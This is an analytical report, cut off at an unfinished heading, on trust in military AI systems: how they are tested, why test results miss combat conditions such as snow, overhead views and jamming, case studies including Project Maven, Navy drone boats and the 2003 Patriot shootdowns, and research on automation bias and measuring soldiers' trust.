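# Trust in Battlefield AI: Why Test Results Fall Short of Combat, and What Would Close the Gap

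## What trust in a military AI system means, and how such systems are tested

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to pick out objects in sensor images, intercept missiles, detect cyber attacks and, more recently, help staffs draw up plans. *Trust in AI* (Balis and O'Neill, 2022), a study for the Royal United Services Institute in London, describes missile defences that detect and destroy incoming missiles without human intervention, on the reasoning that a late response is usually more dangerous than an occasional accident. In many other uses, a person still has to decide whether to act on the software's output, for example by judging whether the shape in an image is really a launcher or whether a proposed plan will work.

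### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust in a military AI system is a user's willingness to act on its output when a mission or lives depend on it. Trustworthiness is how reliably the system does its task in the conditions where people use it. A crew can misjudge that reliability and trust an unreliable system or ignore a reliable one.

Some scholars dislike applying the word "trust" to AI systems because traditional definitions assume that the trusted party has motives as well as competence, and present-day software has no motives. Balis and O'Neill keep the word but require only that people hold positive expectations of how the system will behave. Risk remains part of the idea, since nobody needs trust where nothing can go wrong. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also called the Department of War since September 2025) takes a similar view in its *Developmental Test and Evaluation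 of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), written for people who test AI during development. The guidebook defines trust as a belief that one can depend on the system, above all in uncertain situations, and reliance as the use of the system in those situations.

Calibrated trust is trust that matches trustworthiness, so that users accept correct outputs and reject wrong ones. Balis and O'Neill warn that trusting too little can be as risky as trusting too much. Suppose a system gives 100 answers and 90 are correct. A user who accepts everything acts on 10 errors, and a user who rejects everything discards 90 correct answers. A user who has heard only that the system is right 90% of the time, and so accepts 90 answers at random, will on average still act on 9 errors and discard 9 correct answers. To do better, the user needs a way to tell which answers are doubtful.

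These definitions imply two gaps. The first is between a system's performance in tests and its performance in combat. The second is between its reliability and how much users rely on it, which researchers measure by observing when people accept or override its outputs. Closing one gap does not close the other. For example, a commander may switch off a system that performs exactly as well in combat as it did in tests.

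### How a model gets its behaviour from data

Programmers write the rules of conventional software, but in machine learning, developers collect examples and use an optimisation procedure to find a rule that fits them. The most common military form is supervised learning, in which each example carries a label, such as "tank" or "truck" for an image. The model is a mathematical formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters (an image-recognition model may have hundreds of millions). The procedure compares the model's answers with the labels, scores the errors, adjusts the parameters to improve the score, and repeats until the score stops improving. Developers typically hold back 10 to 30 percent of the data to test the finished model.

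The choice of score matters. The Department of Defense gives the hypothetical example of a chemical-attack detector whose developers penalise missed attacks heavily. Training then pushes the model towards raising the alarm, perhaps so often that troops cannot use the detector, even though it scores very well on the developers' own measure.

The examples matter even more because nothing in this procedure controls the model's answers on inputs unlike those it learned from. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained or tested on and the data it meets in use. Sometimes only the mix of conditions changes. For example, a classifier might be right 98 percent of the time in clear air and 60 percent of the time in smoke. It would score about 96 percent on a test set where 5 percent of the images are smoky, but 79 percent in a battle where half are. The tester could at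 least find this weakness by checking the results on the smoky images, which would be impossible if the test set contained none.

Combat produces such shifts constantly. Fog and snow change how vehicles look. Blasts damage both vehicles and sensors, and even a dirty camera lens can degrade a learned model's performance. Jamming removes or corrupts inputs, and decoys supply false ones. New enemy tactics do not appear in any archived data. Unlike the weather, an opponent will look for the inputs on which the model fails and produce more of them.

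Data to prepare for this are scarce. A commercial system can learn from constant everyday use, but armed forces meet their adversaries only sporadically, as Balis and O'Neill point out. Another difficulty would remain even with plentiful data. Engineers usually know where a physical machine's behaviour changes sharply. They can predict from physics, for example, that an aircraft will handle differently near the speed of sound. The Department of Defense warns that no theory locates the equivalent points for most learned models. A tiny change in the input can flip the output, and the regions where the model fails may be scattered through the normal operating range rather than confined to its edges.

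One partial remedy is to test the model on data its developers have never seen. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI, requires an independent test set that has no examples in common with the developers' data and is withheld from them. The set must include both cases that resemble the training data and cases that do not. The manual concentrates on supervised learning and excludes generative AI, which writes text or makes images, until test procedures for it mature. Language models therefore fall outside the Pentagon's most specific rules for such testing.

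### From requirement to fielding

A major US weapon programme traditionally begins with a requirement, in which a military service describes a capability it lacks. Analysts compare ways of supplying that capability by cost, schedule and performance. A decision called Milestone A then opens a phase of prototyping and risk reduction, for which the Pentagon invites proposals from companies. Milestone B commits the Pentagon to full development.

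The contracts for a military AI system determine what government testers may later see. Standard clauses on "data" may not cover the model's training data, and those on "software" may not cover the model itself.

Developmental testing accompanies the design work, to find faults and check that the product meets its specifications. For an AI component, testers usually start with the model alone, then place it in a digital simulation, connect it to real hardware, and try it in a prototype. Milestone C permits production in small numbers. If the system then passes a readiness review, it can go on to operational testing, in which representative users work with it in realistic conditions to judge whether it is fit for its mission. The results inform the decision to produce at full rate, and the system goes to units in the field. Senior officials must also review autonomous weapons before development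 and again before fielding.

Defense Science Board (2024), a report by the Pentagon's outside advisers, distinguishes developmental tests, which check a system against its design requirements, from operational tests, which check it against its operational intent. For example, a developmental test might show that a drone's image classifier labels 96 percent of stored pictures correctly, while an operational test might show that a tired crew with an intermittent data link receives the label for a launcher after it has driven away. CNAS (2025), a study from a Washington think tank, says more generally that technical measures of a system may not correlate directly with operational performance.

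Real programmes are less orderly than this. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Military Times, 2026) describes one quicker route, a "middle tier" pathway that bypasses traditional acquisition steps. The Pentagon also began rewriting the whole process in November 2025. Its directives, listed in Defense Acquisition Magazine (2026), turn the acquisition system into a "Warfighting Acquisition System" and reform how the services set joint requirements.

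Machine learning complicates this sequence in two ways. Developers retrain models as new data arrive, so the version troops use may differ from the one testers examined. Even an unchanged model can lose accuracy as conditions diverge from its training data, a problem testers call performance drift. For both reasons, the Department of Defense wants testing to continue after fielding, with agreed performance thresholds that trigger intervention.

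### What 299 successful trials prove

In the simplest case, it is easy to calculate how many tests are enough, but the calculation relies on assumptions that are hard to meet for military AI.

Say that a tester wants to claim that a system succeeds at least 99 percent of the time, and wants 95 percent confidence in the claim. If each trial succeeds with probability 0.99 and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times. The tester needs a run so long that a system at 99 percent or worse would produce it no more than 5 percent of the time:

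0.99^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

A tester needs 299 trials without a failure to show, with 95 percent confidence, that a system is at least 99 percent reliable. If one trial fails, the tester needs 473 in total to make the same claim. At the same confidence level, showing 90 percent reliability takes 29 trials without a failure, and showing 99.9 percent takes 2,995.

The calculation holds only if the trials are a random sample of the conditions of use, are independent of one another, and all test the same version of the model. For example, 299 frames from one flight over one field on one sunny morning are not independent, and are closer to a single trial than to 299.

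Suppose the tester runs all 299 trials without jamming, and every one succeeds. In the war that follows, a fifth of all uses take place under jamming, where the system works half the time. Even if it works 99 percent of the time everywhere else, its overall reliability is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.50, or about 89 percent. The tester's calculation was correct, but it applied only to use without jamming. Another thousand trials under the same conditions would have increased the tester's confidence without revealing how often the system fails when jammed.

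Testing five conditions separately, at 299 trials each, would take 1,495 trials. That is a lot for missile launches, though perhaps not for stored images. For conventional machines, testers reduce the number of trials by testing a few well-chosen points and assuming that behaviour changes smoothly between them. That assumption does not reliably hold for learned models, and the Department of Defense cautions that these methods tend to overestimate how predictable such systems are. It recommends estimating average and worst-case performance separately, using "red teams", testers who deliberately look for inputs that make the system fail. Red-teaming finds failures that random sampling would miss, but it cannot replace the 299 trials, because inputs chosen to cause failures do not yield a failure rate.

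Neither method can test a system against tactics the enemy has not yet invented. Someone has to judge whether the test conditions are close enough to those of the expected war, and people in the Pentagon disagree about whose judgement should count.

### Who should define trust

In *Warfighters, Not Engineers, Decide What AI Can Be Trusted* (2025), Morgan Plummer, a former US Army officer and defence official, describes three camps: operators, engineers and officials. He sides with the operators, so he describes the engineers and officials as a critic would.

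According to Plummer, engineers would define a trustworthy system by technical assurance: laboratory tests, independent verification, and resistance to tampering such as data poisoning, in which an adversary corrupts the training data. He expects this approach to produce systems that are secure but brittle or, if such assurance is unattainable, heavy spending on systems that the Pentagon can never fully field. The engineers have a better case than he allows. An operator who has watched a system work 29 times in a row can reasonably conclude only that it is at least 90 percent reliable. So few trials are unlikely to reveal rare failures, and poisoned data may have no visible effect until the enemy exploits it.

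Lawyers, political appointees and compliance officers would ask for explanations of outputs and for a human in the decision loop. Plummer complains that this mostly ensures there is someone to blame. But the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, whom Balis and O'Neill cite, argued in 2018 that nobody needs to trust an AI, because people can engineer it for accountability and hold humans responsible when it fails. Pentagon policy partly reflects this idea. It requires a responsible human chain of command and the ability to detect unintended behaviour and shut a system down. The threat of blame may well make developers and commanders more careful, but it gives less help to a crew that has ten seconds to decide whether the label on the screen is right.

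For operators, the measure of trust is whether soldiers use the system under pressure or go back to laminated checklists. Plummer proposes asking whether a system works with poor or broken communications, reduces mental load, can be connected to a unit's other systems without engineering expertise, and fails gracefully. He wants Congress to formally require an assessment of operator trust before production or deployment, and he wants field units to have money and authority to try systems out themselves. At present, he writes, AI programmes can pass most major reviews without meaningful input from operators.

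Plummer's argument is strongest on test conditions, because soldiers know what a command post is like when the network drops, and a laboratory may never reproduce that. His case for using adoption as the yardstick is weaker, because people also adopt tools that are convenient but give wrong answers. Adoption measures trust, but a commander also needs to know whether the system is trustworthy. Plummer partly concedes this by asking about graceful failure and performance on a broken network, since testers can check both whether or not anyone likes using the system.

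On that reading, the dispute is more about who can delay a programme than about what trust means. The Department of Defense already advises testers to measure users' trust across operational conditions and compare it with the system's actual performance, which requires collecting the engineers' evidence and observing the operators' behaviour in the same trial. It also advises them to judge the quality of training using representative troops rather than engineers, contractors or "golden" crews.

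## Systems that failed when conditions differed from their tests

Armed forces rarely publish how their AI performs outside test conditions, so most of the evidence comes from officials' remarks and press reports. Three cases are detailed enough to examine: an Air Force target recogniser from 2021, the image recognition of the Pentagon's Project Maven as the press described it in 2024, and Navy trials of autonomous boats in 2025. Figures from these past cases are a poor guide to the accuracy of current systems, but the cases still help show how such failures happen.

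### A missile seen from above

In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program performed well when the sensor viewed one surface-to-surface missile from the side and above. The testers then used a different sensor to look for several missiles from almost directly overhead, and Simpson said the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

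A missile on its launcher shows its length and height from the side, but from overhead it may look like a thin strip. A person who has seen only side views can often work out the overhead view, because people know that a missile is a solid object. A model trained on one angle has only the patterns in those images to go on, so it may not recognize the missile from another. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, blames this kind of brittleness on data that contain too much of one vantage point and too little of others.

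Developers of driverless cars can send their cars out to collect the missing images, but armed forces cannot easily photograph Chinese or Russian missiles from every side. Military developers therefore increasingly fill the gaps with synthetic images generated from real ones. They first have to know which images are missing, and the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the Air Force, warns that this can be very hard. The gap in Simpson's case looks avoidable, since satellites and drones mostly supply overhead views and he himself attributed the failure to the wrong training data.

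The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the test cannot show how much each contributed to the 25 percent figure. Simpson's use of "accurate" is also ambiguous. It could mean that only 25 of every 100 alarms were real missiles, in which case operators would waste time on the 75 false ones, or that the program found only 25 of every 100 missiles and missed the rest.

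Retellings have made the result sound firmer than it was. The 90 percent was the program's confidence, though Defense One's headline can make it look like an earlier success rate. The article gives no accuracy figure for the original images. Simpson was talking about a test, but a later Military Times article describes the 25 percent as a score in "real conditions".

### Confidence that did not fall with accuracy

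Simpson worried less about the program's low accuracy than about its overconfidence. Its stated confidence was 90 percent, but it was right about a quarter of the time.

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is correct. Of all the outputs to which it attaches 90 percent confidence, about 90 percent should be right. In symbols, for every confidence level *c*:

P(correct | confidence = c) = c

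If Simpson's two figures are averages over the same outputs, the program missed this standard by 65 percentage points. An operator who relied on its confidence figure would expect 10 errors in 100 outputs but get 75.

This can happen partly because of how models usually compute confidence. A typical image classifier calculates a score for each label it knows and converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. With two labels whose scores are *a* and *b*, the confidence in the first is 1 / (1 + e^−(a−b)), so a lead of 2.2 for the first label gives 90 percent. The formula does not account for how much the image differs from the training data, and an unfamiliar image can also produce a large lead. Simpson did not describe the program's design, so it may have worked differently.

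If the program had reported 25 percent confidence from overhead, it would have been just as inaccurate but much safer to use, because operators would have known to check its outputs. Developers can try to achieve this after training by comparing the model's confidence with its results on data held back from training, then scaling the confidence down where it runs too high. The correction depends on what those data cover, so if they contain only oblique views, the adjusted model may still be badly overconfident from overhead.

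This matters most where a unit uses confidence to decide what a person reviews. Reviewing only outputs below 80 percent confidence would be reasonable with a calibrated model, but in Simpson's test most of the errors could have gone unreviewed under that rule. An enemy could also exploit this weakness, and Simpson mentioned the danger of an adversary planting false data.

### Project Maven and the snow

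The Pentagon began Project Maven in April 2017 with a small team to bring deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind modern image recognition, into military intelligence. A week into combat trials, the algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with an encouraging accuracy of about 80 percent, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*.

The most quoted figures now come from a February 2024 Bloomberg report. Soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, against about 60 percent for Maven, and Maven's figure fell to about 30 percent in snow. The figure from Maven's first trials covered people and buildings as well as vehicles, and the two sets of images may have had little in common, so the difference doesn't show that the software had got worse.

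Snow changes the background even if the target and camera stay in place. A model that has learned from tanks on sand may rely partly on the contrast between a dark hull and pale ground, or on the tracks behind the vehicle, and snow can remove both. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, describe a similar case in which a vision model learns mostly from desert terrain and then struggles in jungle. They note that the Pentagon's usual scale of technical maturity can miss this problem, because a prototype can earn a high rating for working in one realistic setting and still fail on inputs unlike its training data.

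Snow also covers the tank, which makes it harder for anyone to see. To find out how much of the drop was due to the model, a tester would need the soldiers' score on the same snowy images. If their score also fell to 30 percent, the images would be the main cause.

A model with 60 percent accuracy can still be useful when there are more images than people can look at. The Modern War Institute's *MWI Autonomy Papers 2* (2026) notes that algorithms can outdo people at recognising objects at scale, though not necessarily in accuracy. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images show a tank, and an analyst has time to check only 100 images. An analyst who chooses at random will come across one tank on average and has an 84 percent chance of identifying it. A model that finds 60 percent of tanks will flag 60. If it also flags 1 percent of the empty images, the analyst has 99 false alarms among 159 images to check,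 and a good chance of confirming most of the 60 tanks. In snow, with the same false-alarm rate, the model would flag 30 tanks among 129 alarms. The analyst could reject the false alarms but would not see the 70 tanks the model missed.

OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024), drawing on the Bloomberg report, describes a similar division of labour in a 2020 exercise at Fort Liberty in North Carolina. A program scanned satellite images and proposed a decommissioned tank as a target. The system sent a message to a rocket launcher only after soldiers had confirmed the choice.

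No later accuracy figures for Maven appear to be public. The newer figures measure volume. GZERO Media (2026) reports that the system went from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000 after language models were added to it, and that the US has since used it in its war with Iran. Jon Bateman, who hosts a podcast for the Carnegie Endowment, complained in 2026 that the government will not tell the public whether such systems work at all.

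### The average over familiar and unfamiliar conditions

The earlier examples of smoke and jamming both used a weighted average, which applies to any split between familiar and unfamiliar conditions:

accuracy in use = (share of familiar conditions × accuracy there) + (share of unfamiliar conditions × accuracy there)

Take a recogniser that is right 95 percent of the time on the kinds of image it was built for and 30 percent of the time on others. If 60 percent of the images in a campaign are familiar, the result is:

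0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.57 + 0.12 = 0.69

A test on familiar images alone would have shown 95 percent accuracy. If nobody has tested the unfamiliar images, accuracy on them could be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent, so overall accuracy could be anywhere from 57 to 97 percent.

The formula also shows that making this recogniser perfect on familiar images would add 3 points to its overall accuracy, while raising its accuracy on unfamiliar ones from 30 to 60 percent would add 12. Without any improvement, it would reach the 84 percent that the soldiers scored in the Maven comparison only if no more than about 17 percent of the images in a campaign were unfamiliar, since (95 − 84) / (95 − 30) ≈ 0.17.

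No crew would experience the average, however. Accuracy might be 95 percent for a crew in clear weather and 30 percent for a crew in a snowstorm. For the same reason, good calibration on average is not enough. A model that attached 69 percent confidence to every output in this campaign would be perfectly calibrated overall, but it would not help crews decide which outputs to check.

The share of unfamiliar conditions is the hardest number to estimate. Weather records give a fair estimate for snow, but nothing comparable exists for an enemy's future decoys. The National Academies distinguish sound data, in which every example is a valid input, from complete data, which cover all the inputs the system may meet. They consider completeness much harder to achieve. Simpson's first data set may have been sound but incomplete.

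### Boats that rejected their inputs

In May 2025 the Navy tried to launch and recover more than 30 drone boats from a combat ship off California. The boats relied on Lattice, autonomy software from the defence company Anduril. More than a dozen failed to carry out their missions, according to The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025). The failed boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled as a fail-safe, which left them stopped in the water and a hazard to other vessels. Crews were still towing them to shore at nine the next morning.

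Control software commonly checks commands before acting on them and discards any that are in the wrong format or contain an impossible position. A boat left with no valid command needs a default behaviour. Idling is sensible for a single boat in open water, but an idling boat is an obstacle in a crowded exercise and would be a stationary target in combat.

The press accounts do not report which inputs the boats rejected or why. The cause may have been an ordinary configuration error, so the case is weak evidence about learned models. The failure was also easier to notice than the one in the Air Force test, because anyone could see that the boats had stopped, whereas the target recogniser went on producing outputs that looked normal.

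A shared cause is far more likely than coincidence to explain why so many boats stopped together. If each of 30 boats had an independent 10 percent chance of stalling, 13 or more would stall in the same exercise only about twice in a million attempts. Four sailors who commented in the Navy's follow-up report, which the Journal saw, also pointed to a shared cause when they called for the software configuration to be corrected and vetted immediately. Without that, they warned, there would be "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life". The 30 boats were therefore not independent trials, and a fleet running the same faulty software could fail all at once.

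Two other accidents that summer involved different software or different boats. In June a drone boat running software from L3Harris, another defence company, capsized the boat that was towing it and threw the captain into the water. Katrina Manson describes the cause in her book *Project Maven*, in a passage reproduced in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026). An operator on the dock had mistakenly sent a message that released the safety lock on the autonomy mode. Once active, the software had to keep the boat 80 metres from every other object. This rule would have prevented collisions at sea, but under tow it made the boat speed away from the towboat while still tied to it. Engineers afterwards added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their mode prominently. L3Harris said the operator did not work for the company.

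In July a boat stalled during another test, and a second drone boat struck it and vaulted over its deck. Citing an anonymous source with direct knowledge, David Jeans of Reuters reported in August 2025 that both accidents resulted from software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the external autonomy software.

### The manufacturer's reply

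Anduril answered the press reports by saying that trials are meant to find faults. A spokesperson called test failures "a natural – and intentional – part of that process" in Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*. In a longer statement, summarised in Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, the company acknowledged that "we do fail … a lot" and said that journalists had picked a few incidents out of thousands of tests a year. It argued that large exercises bring together systems built on different assumptions and are the right place for such problems to surface. It also said that the boats had to be towed in because of a software fault, which its engineers fixed before testing resumed.

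The company is right that a trial without failures may only mean that the trial was too easy. A boat that stalls off California also does far less harm than one that stalls in a war. But a failure improves the system only if someone finds the cause and repeats the conditions that produced it, and buyers can judge reliability only if they know how many attempts failed. Anduril told Reuters that its Altius drone had flown more than 2,000 hours but did not say how those flights went, and Reuters could not establish how many test flights had failed. The company's reply also does not address the sailors' most serious complaint, that its representatives had misguided the military. A trial cannot show reliably how a system performs if the people running it have wrong information about the system.

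Some faults in Anduril's drones surfaced only in combat. Early in the war, the company sent about 40 Ghost reconnaissance drones to Ukraine, where, according to Reuters' sources, they struggled against Russian jamming. The Journal reported that some Ukrainian soldiers stopped using Altius drones in 2024 after they crashed and missed their targets. Anduril says that jamming troubled everyone at first and that it redesigned Ghost in response. Britain's Defence Ministry says the Ukrainian Navy is satisfied with the Altius drones it received later.

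Military Times' *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (2026) reports that boats of the type that capsized the towboat later helped sink a retired warship in July 2026. Earlier that month, US forces had used three Corsair drone boats to strike an Iranian naval base, their first use of sea drones in combat. Even if all three worked perfectly, three successes would show only that reliability is at least 37 percent, at 95 percent confidence. In October 2026, Anduril and the shipbuilder HD Hyundai demonstrated Lattice on a larger vessel for the Navy. The companies say that the trial included emergency responses to system failures, but The Maritime Executive's *HD Hyundai and Anduril Demonstrate Autonomous Vessel for US Navy* does not report how many failures they tried or how often the vessel recovered.

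## Whether soldiers rely on AI when they should

A wrong output does less harm if the people who receive it can tell it is wrong. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the US Army's Patriot air-defence system twice acted on wrong classifications, shooting down a British Tornado jet and a US Navy F/A-18 and killing three airmen.

### The Patriot shootdowns

The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait on 22 March when Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions. A Royal Air Force board of inquiry traced the error partly to the computer's criteria (Ministry of Defence, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, 2004). The computer recognised such missiles by their flight profile and their failure to answer a radio query known as identification friend or foe (IFF). These criteria were broad enough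 to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado met them. The jet did not answer the query because its IFF equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display.

The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training dealt more with generic threats than with false alarms. The board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. But waiting could have been fatal if the missile had been real, and the crew had little other information. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the US, so it could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

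Commanders then had the batteries keep their launchers on standby as a safeguard, so the computer could track targets but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. In *Patriot Wars*, the Army psychologist John Hawley (2017) describes how this safeguard failed. Electromagnetic interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. The batteries were in automatic mode, in which Patriot fires unless a person stops it, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no ballistic missile, and its seeker picked up the F/A-18 instead.

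The Defense Science Board (2005) judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success because it engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended and probably stopped every one. The board blamed the shootdowns of friendly aircraft on a complex chain of failures, including poor identification friend or foe (IFF) and weak data links between air-defence systems. It also criticised Patriot's largely automatic way of operating, which suited heavy missile attacks better than airspace with many friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more control through changes to the software, displays and training.

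Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days the board examined, and Patriot shot down only one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 sorties. But US crews fired at only 11 targets, and Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the share of mistaken engagements at 18 percent. When real threats are this rare, a system that almost never mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile can still be wrong in nearly a fifth of its engagements.

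In 2003, Patriot used rule-based automation with criteria written by engineers, so investigators could read the criteria and see that they were too broad. A learned model has no such written criteria, and Patriot's record doesn't show how often one would misclassify an aircraft. Patriot crews had to watch a mostly reliable system for long periods and then decide very quickly whether to believe it. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's study, described this as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. Crews overseeing a learned model would have the same job.

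Skills also fade when people seldom use them. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had focused on ballistic missiles for 12 years and lost some of their ability to keep track of aircraft. Hawley reports that operational tests had also shown that Patriot could misclassify what it tracked, but that developers did not fully fix the problem and crew training did not cover it.

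### Automation bias and disuse

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automation more than its reliability warrants. It leads people to act on wrong outputs, as the Patriot crews did, or to overlook a threat because no alarm sounded. People make the opposite error, called disuse, when they reject or switch off automation that would have served them better than their own judgement. Researchers who study computer-generated advice call a similar tendency algorithm aversion.

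Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. They suggest that disuse gets less attention than automation bias partly because people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action.

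The military went from relying on Patriot too much to relying on it too little. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives before a unit could get permission, so the order effectively stopped Patriot from doing its job. Fortunately, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

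To measure reliance, researchers need to know whether each output was right and what the user did with it:

| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | Correct output used | Correct output lost |
| AI is wrong | Error acted on | Error caught |

If soldiers often reject the AI's correct outputs, that suggests disuse (relying on it too little), and if they often act on its errors, that suggests automation bias (relying on it too much). A single mistake proves neither, because even a careful user will sometimes be wrong by chance.

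Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations, and 80 are correct. One user accepts them all, and another accepts 80 at random. A third can often tell which are correct, and accepts 72 of those 80 but only 5 of the 20 wrong ones.

| User | Correct, accepted | Correct, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | Sound decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
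| Accepts 80 at random | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 68 |
| Discriminates | 72 | 8 | 5 | 15 | 87 |

The random and the discriminating user accept almost the same number of recommendations, 80 and 77, so the acceptance rate alone would barely distinguish them. A better measure is the difference between how often a user accepts correct recommendations and how often they accept wrong ones. That difference is 65 percentage points for the discriminating user (90 percent minus 25 percent) and zero for the other two.

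Accepting every recommendation can be better than discriminating between them. Discriminating prevents 15 errors but loses 8 correct recommendations, so accepting everything is better if losing a correct recommendation does more than about 1.9 times (15 / 8) as much harm as acting on a wrong one. That could be true under a heavy missile attack, and Hawley accepts that operators who trust the automation too little could be overwhelmed in one. It was much less likely over Iraq, where friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered missiles.

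The 11 Patriot engagements include only cases in which crews accepted the system's classification, because they leave out any false tracks at which crews held fire. An experimenter who knows the right answer to every question can measure how often people accept or reject the AI's answers, both when those answers are right and when they are wrong.

### An experiment with 9,000 people

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes an experiment with about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 each in the US, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which the aircraft was partly or wholly obscured and they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer.

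In most rounds, participants then received advice, which the survey attributed to either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either having "undergone extensive testing and training" or still being tested and trained. The experimenters decided at random whether the advice was right, so advice from an adviser described as extensively tested was no more likely to be right.

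Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. In Horowitz and Kahn's statistical model, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched after AI advice 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak in the middle group to a beginner's overconfidence, in which people know enough to feel that they understand AI but too little to see its limits.

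People switched about 1.7 percentage points more often when the AI adviser was described as extensively tested. This small effect shows that a description can raise trust without making the system more trustworthy. A label such as "tested" could also raise a crew's trust in a military system that nobody has tested in the conditions where the crew will use it.

These switching rates do not measure automation bias directly, because they include changes from wrong answers to right ones. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the 5 practice rounds, little better than guessing, so many had good reason to take advice. The drop from 25 to 16 percent could mean that knowledgeable people rejected more bad advice, or that they ignored more good advice. Few participants were that knowledgeable, as only 25 of 9,016 answered both quiz questions about AI fully correctly.

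Kahn and colleagues (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets' trust was better calibrated, which may reflect their military training and their lessons on AI. But the cadets were volunteers. They had also had more time to get used to AI, including chatbots, because they took the survey in May 2025, at least two years after Horowitz and Kahn surveyed the public. The 12-minute survey also did not put participants under the stress that a Patriot crew faces.

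More accurate software may not solve the problem. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. In the earlier example, the discriminating user let 5 of 20 errors through. If an improved system made only 5 errors but the user stopped checking, the same number would get through, although the user would receive more correct recommendations.

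### What the Army asked and recorded

The US Army has tried to measure trust among soldiers who handle armed robots and drones. In 2023 the Pentagon set up a Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation, and an Army laboratory in New Jersey took on the weapons work. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe six events with 114 soldiers, from a tabletop wargame to live firing with an armed drone and a four-legged robot that carried a gun.

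The laboratory considered existing trust questionnaires too general. These had been validated mainly on civilians and on young service members with little operational experience, and they did not cover the stress of battle or machines that can kill. With advice from West Point staff, the laboratory wrote questions in which soldiers compared the AI with a "battle buddy" on tasks such as staying concealed, providing covering fire, guarding a flank and avoiding friendly fire.

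The new questionnaire did not work well either. The laboratory used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups questions by how similarly people answer them. If the questions all measure trust, each group should make sense as a part of trust. Three of the four groups roughly did: whether the device follows the mission plan, whether it is dangerous, and how it compares with a soldier. The fourth made little sense because positive questions about trust counted negatively in it. Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that this version may not be a clear measure of trust, and that some questions were confusing or asked two things at once.

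The researchers also recorded what soldiers did. For a month, they accompanied units through training and mock battles. Commanders and operators wore audio recorders, and operators also wore body cameras. The recordings cover soldiers planning missions, operating the machines against an opposing force, assessing damage and reviewing their own performance. In a virtual version of the exercise, the laboratory measured how much soldiers relied on the equipment. It was still analysing the recordings when it published.

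Recordings seem more promising than another questionnaire, because a soldier may tick "trust" on a form and still send a scout to check what the drone has reported. But to tell whether soldiers rely on the drone when they should, someone must also establish whether it was right each time. Collecting enough cases can be hard. During the live firing, one exercise ended when all three drones had broken.

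### Judging plans that cannot be marked right or wrong

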